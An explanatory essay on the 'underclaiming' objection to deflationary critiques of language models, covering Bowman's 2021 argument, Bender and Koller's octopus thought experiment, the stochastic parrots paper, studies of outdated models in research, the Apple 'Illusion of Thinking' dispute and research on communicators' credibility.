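# The Underclaiming Objection to Deflationary Critiques of Language Models

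## What critics of language models claim and what "underclaiming" means

The underclaiming objection is the argument that playing down what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do is as harmful an error as exaggerating it. Samuel Bowman of New York University named the error in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which he wrote for colleagues in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Bowman warned that if they kept underclaiming, they would lose their credibility and be poorly prepared to plan for more capable systems.

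The objection is usually aimed at deflationary critiques, which are arguments that language models are much less than they appear, for example that they only recombine text. The two best-known critiques are papers by the linguist Emily Bender and various co-authors, and much of the dispute is about exactly what those papers claimed.

### Language models, training and test scores

A language model is a computer system that predicts text by assigning a likelihood to each word or fragment that might come next or, in some designs, fill a gap. Engineers were using language models in speech recognition by the early 1980s, though older models usually based each prediction on five words or fewer. Most current models use the transformer, a type of neural network that can use much longer passages and has kept improving as developers enlarged it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru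 and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's BERT at 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 175 billion.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it for particular uses. They may train it further on chosen examples, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or for answers that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code.

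The difference matters when interpreting old results. A base model given an arithmetic question produces a likely continuation of a web page, which may not be the right answer. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay analyzing the debate over Bender's work, cites a test in which the researcher Allyson Ettinger had BERT fill the gap in "A robin is not a ____". BERT's top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". BERT may have failed to grasp the word "not", but its developers had pretrained it only to predict likely words, which is a different task from stating truths.

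A system's capability is what people can get it to do under stated conditions, whatever goes on inside it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing time they use to draw out its best performance, so a failure with poor elicitation is weak evidence that the system lacks a capability.

Most public claims about capability rest on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models. A high score may not show that a model has the skill the benchmark is named for. In 2019, Niven and Kao investigated BERT's surprisingly good results on a test of argument comprehension. When they added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that certain words no longer gave away the right answer, BERT did no better than guessing. Developers can also train a model, knowingly or not, on the test questions. Even without these problems, performance in controlled tests often overstates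 how useful a system is in practice, a discrepancy that the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". Low scores can also mislead, either because researchers elicited the model's abilities poorly or because the model they tested was already out of date.

### The octopus argument

By 2020, researchers were routinely writing that BERT and related models "understand" or "comprehend" language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) called such statements "gross overclaims" if the researchers meant human-like understanding. Their argument starts from definitions.

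Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I. Each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to a communicative intent i that a speaker can use e to evoke. The intent concerns something in a real or imagined world, such as a window the speaker wants open or the balance of a bank account. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. People do this using the expression's conventional meaning s, which stays constant across all its uses. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. A listener works out s, then combines it with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to arrive at i.

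Plain text contains only the expressions (the e's). Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text lacks the information to learn either relation, and that more text would not help. They illustrate this with a thought experiment.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. O then grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

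How long the deception lasts depends on the topic. O can easily keep up chat about daily life, because such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks about B's experience with it. O cannot connect "rope" or "coconut" to any object, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. The reply may well satisfy A, but if it does, A has supplied all the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O fails because a useful reply requires matching words to things and reasoning about them. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

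In another example, they imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, and nothing else, and then asking it to run a program. They grant that the test is absurdly unfair. Their point is that it is unfair because the training data never showed what programs do.

The two claims here need different treatment. One is nearly a matter of definition. If meaning is a link to something outside language, then text alone does not contain it. Bowman accepts this as "sound and important", at least under some mainstream definitions of "meaning", and observes that it doesn't imply anything about how well a model will do on text-only tasks. By this definition, a translation program could contain a rich internal model of the world and still operate without meaning, if it had built that model from language alone.

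But Bender and Koller also made a claim about behaviour. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep forming new intents about a changing world and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is a weak prediction, since it does not specify which test the system would fail or when. They made a stronger claim in their appendix, where they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Its continuations began with seven, six, ten and five, and one contained no number at all. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

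That claim did not hold up for long. The blogger Gwern Branwen put several of the paper's prompts to GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some careful prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears. *To Dissect an Octopus* defends the paper on the ground that the scenarios were meant to illustrate what O's training lacks, not to serve as a diagnostic test. That defence works for the bear scenario but less well for the arithmetic, where the paper made a claim about what a whole class of systems could not do. Still, no such result would refute the definitional claim, as its proponents recognised. They wrote that if programs trained purely on text ever translated as accurately as those trained on paired translations, the consequence might be that accurate translation does not require understanding.

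Bender and Koller's argument is also limited to systems trained *only* to predict text, which is how they defined a language model. They allowed that unit tests (small programs that pair a piece of code with its expected output) would give a learner "partial grounding", and that pictures or labelled examples could supply some too. Today's leading systems are also fine-tuned on human preferences and checkable answers, and many train on images. So even a reader who accepts their definition of meaning needs further argument to apply their 2020 conclusion to these systems.

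### Stochastic parrots

The paper that gave the debate its slogan asked whether language models can be too big. It was famous before it appeared, because Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 involved it; Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* collects the press coverage. The slogan itself comes late in the paper, in a passage on why machine-written text seems coherent. Readers, Bender and colleagues argue, automatically build a picture of whoever produced the words in front of them, and they do so even when nobody did. They then describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It does this "according to probabilistic information about how they combine", they write, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

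Much of this restates the octopus argument, but the paper goes further in one sentence, asserting that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world". Whether a network contains something like a model of the world is a question about its internal workings that researchers can investigate, and no definition of meaning settles it in advance.

Most of the paper is about other problems, beginning with the environment. One training procedure for a transformer emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives or Sudan should bear the consequences when nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The next problem is the training data. The builders of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had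 linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Internet text over-represents such groups and their prejudices, and developers had gathered too much of it for anyone to document. Bender and colleagues also worry that high benchmark scores were drawing research effort away from real language understanding.

Further harms come from the output. Models repeat stereotypes and abuse, which then enter the training data of later models. Extremists could fill recruitment forums with synthetic supporters. Fluency makes mistakes in translations harder to notice, and the paper cites the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture to humanities scholars, Bender (2025) summarised the paper largely as a list of such risks and costs.

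Hardly any of these harms depends on the models being weak, and several require them to be fairly good, since unconvincing fake text would not recruit anyone. Reading the paper as a prediction that language models would be useless is therefore a mistake, although a hurried reader could easily take the sentence "no actual language understanding is taking place" that way.

### Underclaiming and overclaiming

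Overclaiming, or hype, is stating or implying that AI systems are more capable than they are, and underclaiming is stating or implying that they are less capable. An author can underclaim without stating anything false, by reporting a true result about a weak old model and leaving out its name and date, which can suggest something false about current models. Several of Bowman's case studies follow this pattern.

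By this standard, Bender and Koller's definitional claim is not underclaiming, because it concerns meaning and leaves open what models can do. Bowman mainly objected to later papers that cited it as though it had shown what models fail to do. In their acknowledgements, Bender and Koller thank Bowman for discussions. Both papers argue that claims should match the facts, and Bowman wrote that hype remained real and harmful.

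Bowman says in a footnote that overclaiming usually means overstating one's *own* methods or ideas, while underclaiming often means playing down existing ones, which are frequently other people's. This difference may help explain why underclaiming gets past reviewers. A researcher who inflates a result has an obvious interest in doing so, and colleagues know to look for it, but someone who understates what an existing system can do may seem cautious.

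### From 2021 to December 2026

When Bowman wrote, GPT-3 could produce a few paragraphs that seemed coherent. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, general-purpose systems could not reliably pass professional exams in law and medicine, write working software from a simple prompt, or match specialists on PhD-level science questions. By the end of 2025, the leading systems did all three. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

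Models have also improved in time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, coding agents could reliably finish some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Performance stayed "jagged", meaning that the same systems still failed at some tasks that look simple. Based on evidence up to December 2025, most experts agreed that AI could not carry out multi-day projects on its own, use a robot to do useful housework, very reliably avoid false statements, or solve mathematical problems that require novel insight.

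The first of those limits was weakening within a year. As of December 2026, frontier models, the most capable available, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These results alone don't settle the argument, because a critic can accept all of them and still deny that the systems understand anything. One dispute is whether "stochastic parrot" describes only a mechanism, as Bender maintains, or whether readers can reasonably take it as a judgment of ability. Another is whether understatement does as much harm as hype, which Bowman thought was most severe in company publicity and the media. Part of the answer depends on whether past predictions about AI were too low more often than too high, and whether any government prepared less as a result. Enthusiasts and sceptics also share a practical problem, which is that a careful statement about what AI cannot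 do may be false by the time anyone reads it.

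## How research papers came to understate what language models could do

Bowman's case studies cover four ways of giving a false impression of current systems, mostly from true results.

### Old failures cited against new systems

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, after automatically adding a distracting sentence to each passage. People still coped well, but many of the leading systems did not. The result set off what Bowman considers a much-needed wave of research into the weaknesses of neural networks.

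All of those systems predated modern pretraining. Three years later, Tal Linzen cited the study in an award-winning paper to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". Linzen wrote that their behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input was "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

By then, researchers had run newer models on the same test. Bowman compares three systems by their F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. AddSent and AddOneSent are the two versions of SQuAD with distracting sentences.

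| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Measured as the distance from 100, error on AddSent fell by about half in two years, from 61 points to 31. On AddOneSent it fell from 50 to 23. BERT-Base and XLNet-Base were the smaller versions of their models, and Bowman knew of no results from newer models.

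The table also partly supports Linzen. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on AddSent than on the original questions, while ReasoNet had scored 42 points lower. An author in 2020 could fairly have said that distracting sentences still hurt the newer models, but the 2017 study could not show how much, or whether the newer models failed in the same way.

Reported failures also go out of date faster than reported successes. As Bowman points out in a footnote, developers try to make each new model keep the successes of the last one and fix its failures. A reported success will therefore usually hold for later models, but a reported failure may not hold even for the next one.

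### The age of the models in new papers

Authors can create the same false impression by running new experiments on an old model. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers about pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None analysed a model released since summer 2019. Five studied only BERT, from autumn 2018, and the median gap between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. A later check of EMNLP, another large conference, in late 2021 gave a median of two years.

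Researchers had respectable reasons for the delay. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often stay with an older model to reproduce effects that others have observed. However, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT, have nearly the same design and programming interface, so most of these researchers could have run their analysis on the newer models too. Doing so might have changed some conclusions. On the Winograd Schema test, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

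This delay can mislead even a conscientious reader. The recent literature includes the successes of the newest systems alongside the failures of systems two or three years older. To a reader who doesn't notice the difference in age, the failures look like a reason to doubt the successes.

Ten papers are a very small sample, but researchers published much larger counts in 2026. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared or evaluated language models. The newest model tested in each publication had a median age of 474 days when the publication came out. That median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 482 in 2024 and 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026.

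These lags are shorter than the one Bowman found at NAACL, although he sampled a different kind of paper. But developers now release models so often that a great deal changes in a year and a half. Among publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model, 69% of those from 2023 came out after the successor, as did 97% of those from 2026. Gabashvili notes that a successor is not necessarily better at the task in question, but a reader of these papers could rarely assume that the tested model was the latest one.

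Peer review explains only part of the delay. The newest model in the median journal article was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 days more. Of the articles that appeared after a successor's release, 81% were already behind at submission. Preprints, which don't wait for review, tested newer models, but the median age was still 218 days. Gabashvili found no sign that complex or human-judged evaluations used older models than simple or automated ones.

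*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, reports a wider gap between journal articles and preprints. The models tested had a median age of 395 days in the articles and 56 days in the preprints, though three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested models that were 455 to 722 days old. The audit's authors picked the 40 publications for their own purposes, so these figures may not be typical.

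The lag is best documented in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) searched PubMed and found that the average age of the newest model named in a study grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials, which doctors and regulators generally trust most, were further behind than other experimental designs. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint.

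Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the difference had more to do with which models the trials used than with how slow trials are. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used one from a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, although only 22 trials were in that group. Half of the trials did not specify which version they had tested.

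A model's age is a crude measure of its ability, because a new model can be small and cheap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead compared models by ability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each of 12,668 papers, they measured the gap between the best model the paper tested and the best model publicly available at the time of the tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it was growing by about four points a year.

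The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a date for their tests. For the rest, they generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap remained positive and kept growing under every assumption they tried about the missing dates.

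Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% with each year of publication. Papers often omit details about elicitation too. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21% of the full papers about such models disclosed whether the researchers had switched this on. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without tools, web search or extended reasoning, and whose abstract reports that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". In their example, a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, and a doctor who reads the abstract or the article may reasonably believe it.

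These measurements do not show how many conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluations on newer models, where some of the failures would persist, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The 52.5% figure is also not a rate of underclaiming, since a paper that reports a success can generalise too far and produce hype. The measurements do show that the conditions for the mistake Bowman described were at least as common in 2026 as when he described it.

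### An argument about meaning cited as a finding

Bowman also found papers that cited Bender and Koller's octopus argument as an experimental result, although it rests on a definition of meaning. In 2020, for example, Utama and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied the success of large fine-tuned models and found them to be "simply better in leveraging biased patterns". They cited Bender and Koller, who had reported no such experiment.

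Jang and Lukasiewicz made a subtler mistake in 2021. They wrote that Bender and Koller had shown it to be impossible to learn the meaning of language from the form of sentences alone, and offered this as a reason for a new kind of regularisation, a way of constraining a model during training. But a model with better regularisation still learns from form alone, so the new technique cannot supply the missing meaning if the octopus argument is right. Any improvement it brings must come from solving some more ordinary problem that the argument does not address. Bowman writes that a reader would naturally conclude that Bender and Koller had identified a specific flaw in recent models that engineers could fix.

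This kind of citation is harder to correct than an outdated test result. Anyone can rerun the SQuAD test on a newer model, but when an author cites a definitional argument as evidence of poor performance, there is no experiment to repeat. Bender and Koller share some responsibility, since their paper also made predictions about behaviour, including the failed one about arithmetic. But the researchers Bowman quotes relied on the argument about meaning.

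### Tests made of a model's own mistakes

An adversarially collected test set consists of items chosen because some model got them wrong. Typically, paid contributors write questions while a model answers in real time, and the researchers reward them for finding questions on which it fails. Such tests can expose gaps in a model's training, but Bowman argues that the absolute scores are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

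Suppose model A answers 10,000 ordinary questions and gets 95% right. Researchers then make a test from its 500 mistakes. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. It would also score 0% if it had gotten 99.9% right and the test consisted of its ten mistakes.

Model B is just as accurate as A, with 500 mistakes of its own. Its score on the new test depends entirely on how many of those mistakes the two models share:

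score of B = 1 − (mistakes shared with A ÷ 500)

| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 questions | Mistakes shared with A | Score on A's 500 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 500 | 0% |
| B, if the mistakes overlap heavily | 95% | 450 | 10% |
| B, if they overlap only by chance | 95% | 25 | 95% |
| B, if they do not overlap | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| C | 99% | 100 | 80% |

Model C makes a fifth as many mistakes as B, but it could score 20 points lower on this test because A also made all of C's mistakes. Models with similar designs and training data are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A whole group of models may therefore score poorly mainly because they resemble the model used to build the test.

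People could fail in the same way. Many disagreements between annotators of language data come down to judgment, so even a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority. That person would score 0% on a test made only of the items where they disagreed.

Authors who cite such tests often leave out how the items were chosen. In 2020, Talmor and colleagues used results from one such test to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Bowman makes a related complaint about the stochastic parrots paper, in which Bender and colleagues cited results from AFLite, a method that filters test items using a group of weak models, and described it as "careful manipulation of the test data to remove spurious cues". Because the filtering models are weak, a strong model will not automatically score zero on the remaining items, but the filter can still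 lower its score by an arbitrary amount for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure.

The phrase would have fairly described Niven and Kao's negated test items, which they made by a fixed rule regardless of whether BERT had got the originals right.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered an argument about test design. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments at Apple on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The main models tested were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all less than six months old, so the evidence was current.

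The Apple team used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, a group of actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

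Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The team concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" and may be facing "fundamental barriers".

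Lawsen (2025) published a reply within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point was that the Apple team had included River Crossing puzzles with no solution and counted each one as a failure. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs of actors and agents.

Lawsen also objected to the requirement that models list every move. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. In someone else's replication, a model stopped partway, writing that this was "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, four leading models wrote one with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too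 few trials for firm statistics.

But output length cannot explain the results at eight disks, because that solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching the token limit and suggests that they misjudge how much they can output. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. This is strong evidence against Lawsen's suggestion, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

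Strict grading may explain part of the collapse. Lawsen gives a formula for the chance that every token in a long answer is right, and it can be applied to moves as well. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time has a 73% chance of completing five disks without error, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and practically none for ten. On a graph, that looks like a sudden failure of reasoning, even though the model is equally reliable at every step. But a constant error rate doesn't easily explain why, in the Apple team's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

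In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that larger groups need a boat for four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure", but did not say plainly that the original River Crossing puzzles of this size were impossible. They kept their main conclusion because models mostly failed River Crossing even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. They also defended their decision not to let models use tools such as code, comparing the objection to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand in a mathematics exam when software could give the answer instantly.

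Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position already reached, so that length was not a problem. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onward and often repeating legal moves back and forth in a loop.

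The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A larger boat makes the puzzle much easier, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three. But Gemini also had little trouble with small puzzles that use a boat for two, the kind the Apple team had based its revised claim on.

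The Tower of Hanoi finding has therefore held up. In the first half of 2025, several leading models could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure by writing down every step. However, the River Crossing finding does not hold for reasoning models in general. The experiments also did not establish a fundamental barrier, since they covered only a few models from a few months of development.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what to measure. If the question is what people can get a model to do, a program that solves 15 disks is a success. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know how well a model reasons unaided, so they can fairly exclude code, particularly as solutions to such a famous puzzle are probably in the training data. But treating a result about unaided reasoning as a measure of what people can get a model to do understates the model's capability. According to Dellibarda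 Varela and colleagues, critics did much the same when they treated the Apple paper as conclusive evidence that reasoning models were "mere stochastic parrots".

### Why researchers understate what models can do

Bowman attributed underclaiming mainly to a well-meant reaction against hype. He argued that after years of impressive scores followed by disappointment, researchers had come to treat all good news with extreme skepticism. When he posted a draft online for comment, one reader agreed with his criticism of particular papers but doubted this explanation, arguing that academics underclaim in many fields, including those with no hype to fight.

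The reader proposed more mundane causes. Authors who have built a new system want the existing ones to look as bad as possible, so that the improvement seems larger. They also want their work to address a real, unsolved problem. And academics are careless with citations. Once a paper becomes the customary citation for some point, others copy the reference without checking it, and authors keep citing even retracted papers.

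These causes fit several of Bowman's examples better than his explanation does. Jang and Lukasiewicz described a flaw in language models to introduce their remedy for it. Another paper cited Jia and Liang's SQuAD result as a problem that its new method would address. The reader observed that it would be odd to fight hype by writing that NLP systems cannot do something and then present a system that can. A third paper, a broad review, appeared to have repeated an old description of the SQuAD result, including the claim that the systems tested were state of the art.

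Another reader pointed to the paper on Delphi, a model trained to make ethical judgments. The paper reported that Delphi scored 91% on its test while GPT-3 scored 52%, about the level of chance. But GPT-3 had received no examples of the test's unusual format. With a few examples and some basic work on the prompt, it scored 84%, though the abstract gave only the 52% figure.

Bowman replied that this all sounded right and was close to what he had written in an earlier draft. He said he had changed it for three reasons. A charitable account of people's motives was less likely to put off the researchers he was criticising. A growing share of NLP papers, possibly a majority, analysed existing models or built datasets, and their authors had no new system to promote. The fuller account would also have taken more space than he had. He conceded that his framing was too charitable, to the point of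 suggesting implausible motives for some authors. The abstract published in May 2022 still describes the practice as well-meaning and often a response to hype.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If researchers are overcorrecting for hype, it may be enough to persuade them that understatement does harm too. If they are trying to make their own systems look good, persuasion will help less, and reviewers will have to insist on comparisons with strong, properly prompted models.

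In a later study, Gringras and Salahshoor predicted before their analysis that papers with negative conclusions would test weaker models than papers with positive ones, as one would expect if authors were choosing old models to make AI look bad. They found no such pattern. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points *closer* to the frontier, with a margin of error from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Outdated models seem to be about as common in favourable papers as in unfavourable ones, which suggests that cost, access and habit matter more than any wish to make AI look bad. But the prediction covered only the models that authors chose to test, not how they cite older work, which is where most of Bowman's examples come from.

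## Why understatement is said to do harm

Wrong beliefs about what language models can do waste researchers' time, because people work on problems that the models no longer have. Bowman adds that a field which lets misleading claims stand will lose the trust of funders, reporters and companies. Overclaiming and underclaiming both cause these harms. The two harms he ties specifically to underclaiming, lost credibility and poor preparation, each depend on a series of assumptions.

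### The credibility argument

Language models commonly show serious biases about race and gender, and by 2021 companies were using them widely anyway, for example to moderate online content. Bowman knew of no reliable way to remove the biases and saw no reason to think that larger models would lack them. Someone therefore had to persuade the operators to fix their systems or use them less. He thought that researchers might be tempted to play up the models' limitations in the hope of discouraging harmful uses, which he calls "strategic underclaiming". His account of how this backfires has five steps:

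1. An operator sees that a system works for the operator's own purposes.
2. Critics say that the system does not understand language, or something equally broad and negative.
3. The operator decides that the critics are wrong about the system.
4. The operator then discounts the same critics' warning about bias, which is true.
5. The operator keeps running a harmful system that it would otherwise have fixed or withdrawn.

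An employer who rejects the critics because a program sorts job applications satisfactorily may be making a logical mistake. The program can do this without understanding the applications in Bender and Koller's sense, so its success does not contradict the critics. But Bowman's argument requires only that the employer think there is a contradiction, and most people who hear that a program understands nothing will probably expect it to work badly.

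The final step is weaker because it assumes that operators would act on a warning they believed. Bowman himself points out that the operator is often not the person harmed. A company that saves money by screening applicants automatically may believe everything the critics say about bias and keep doing it anyway. It might stop only in response to a lawsuit or a regulator, and then the critics' credibility with judges and officials matters more than their credibility with the company.

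The argument also applies only to operators who have already seen a system work. In *Podcast episode* (2023), Chris Potts described a different kind of case to Bowman. Potts gets emails much like one from someone who is using his sentiment model to assess job applications and wants help with the software. The model was trained on film reviews and has no information about professional life, so the results could be disastrous. Potts is tempted to answer "No way", though this might be under-hyping, since some version of the project would probably work. An overly negative answer could prevent harm here, and it would not contradict anything the person had seen.

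Bowman replied that an expert can give such a person a rigorous answer, with evidence of the specific ways in which the project will go wrong. This works when the evidence exists and the expert has time to present it. He also told Potts that he had written the paper about how researchers talk to one another, much more than to the press. This makes the credibility argument somewhat harder to apply, because few operators read conference papers. By 2023, when he was on sabbatical at the AI company Anthropic, Bowman had begun to see the risk more clearly among people outside the academic field. He feared that they would think its researchers had no interest in real progress, and that the field would split over whether models work. Developers see every day what their own systems can do, so the first step of the argument fits them particularly well.

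### What research on credibility adds

Bowman had no data on how often this kind of communication backfires. When an online reader of his draft asked whether any empirical base existed, he called this a missed opportunity and said he had lacked the time and expertise to pursue it. He suspected that other applied fields had faced something similar but knew of no good analogy. Research on witnesses, vaccines and drug education provides some evidence.

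Bowman starts from the claim that operators trust what they see over what critics tell them. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, gives this some support. Personal experience was the main reason people gave for trusting or distrusting generative AI, ahead of media reports and AI companies. But experience can also help the critics when users encounter the failures the critics described.

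*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested whether a speaker's mistake on one subject makes people trust them less on another. Participants heard from two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to the British Psychological Society, they at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People favoured well-calibrated witnesses, whose confidence matched how often they were right.

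This is good evidence that critics' wrong claims about ability lead people to disregard their warnings about bias. It also suggests that critics lose the most credibility when they are both wrong and confident. A researcher who wrote in 2020 that language models would probably struggle with arithmetic for some years risked less credibility than one who wrote that no pure language model could ever do it.

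Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found a similar pattern with an imaginary government announcement. In November 2020 they told 328 adults in the UK about a new COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

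The two groups had trusted the government representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both after the new figure, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, and the groups ended about a third of a standard deviation apart. Both announcements were wrong, since 40% was also outside the range, so admitting uncertainty reduced the loss of trust without preventing it. Batteux and colleagues had expected the uncertain announcement to be less persuasive at first, and they cite earlier work in which people told to expect uncertainty did trust a speaker less, so the equal trust at the start may not hold everywhere.

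Distrust can also spread from one product to a whole class of products. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that the way scientists and politicians communicated about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines *in general*. Of those, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% felt that important information was missing. But respondents were explaining their own attitudes, and some may have settled on a respectable reason afterwards.

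Drug education is the closest parallel, because much of the audience has tried the product. In *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults*, a set of interviews in Sweden, users and non-users accepted that cannabis carries some risks but found official information less credible because it dwelt so heavily on harm. Australian health workers described the same problem in *Practitioners’ perspectives on unintended effects of illicit drug use prevention*. They said that advertisements showing a methamphetamine user smashing up a hospital fail because most people who take the drug never become violent and so do not recognise themselves. Teenagers treated one anti-cannabis campaign featuring human-sized sloths as a joke. These are interviews and professional opinions, so they cannot show how many people ignored a warning they would otherwise have followed.

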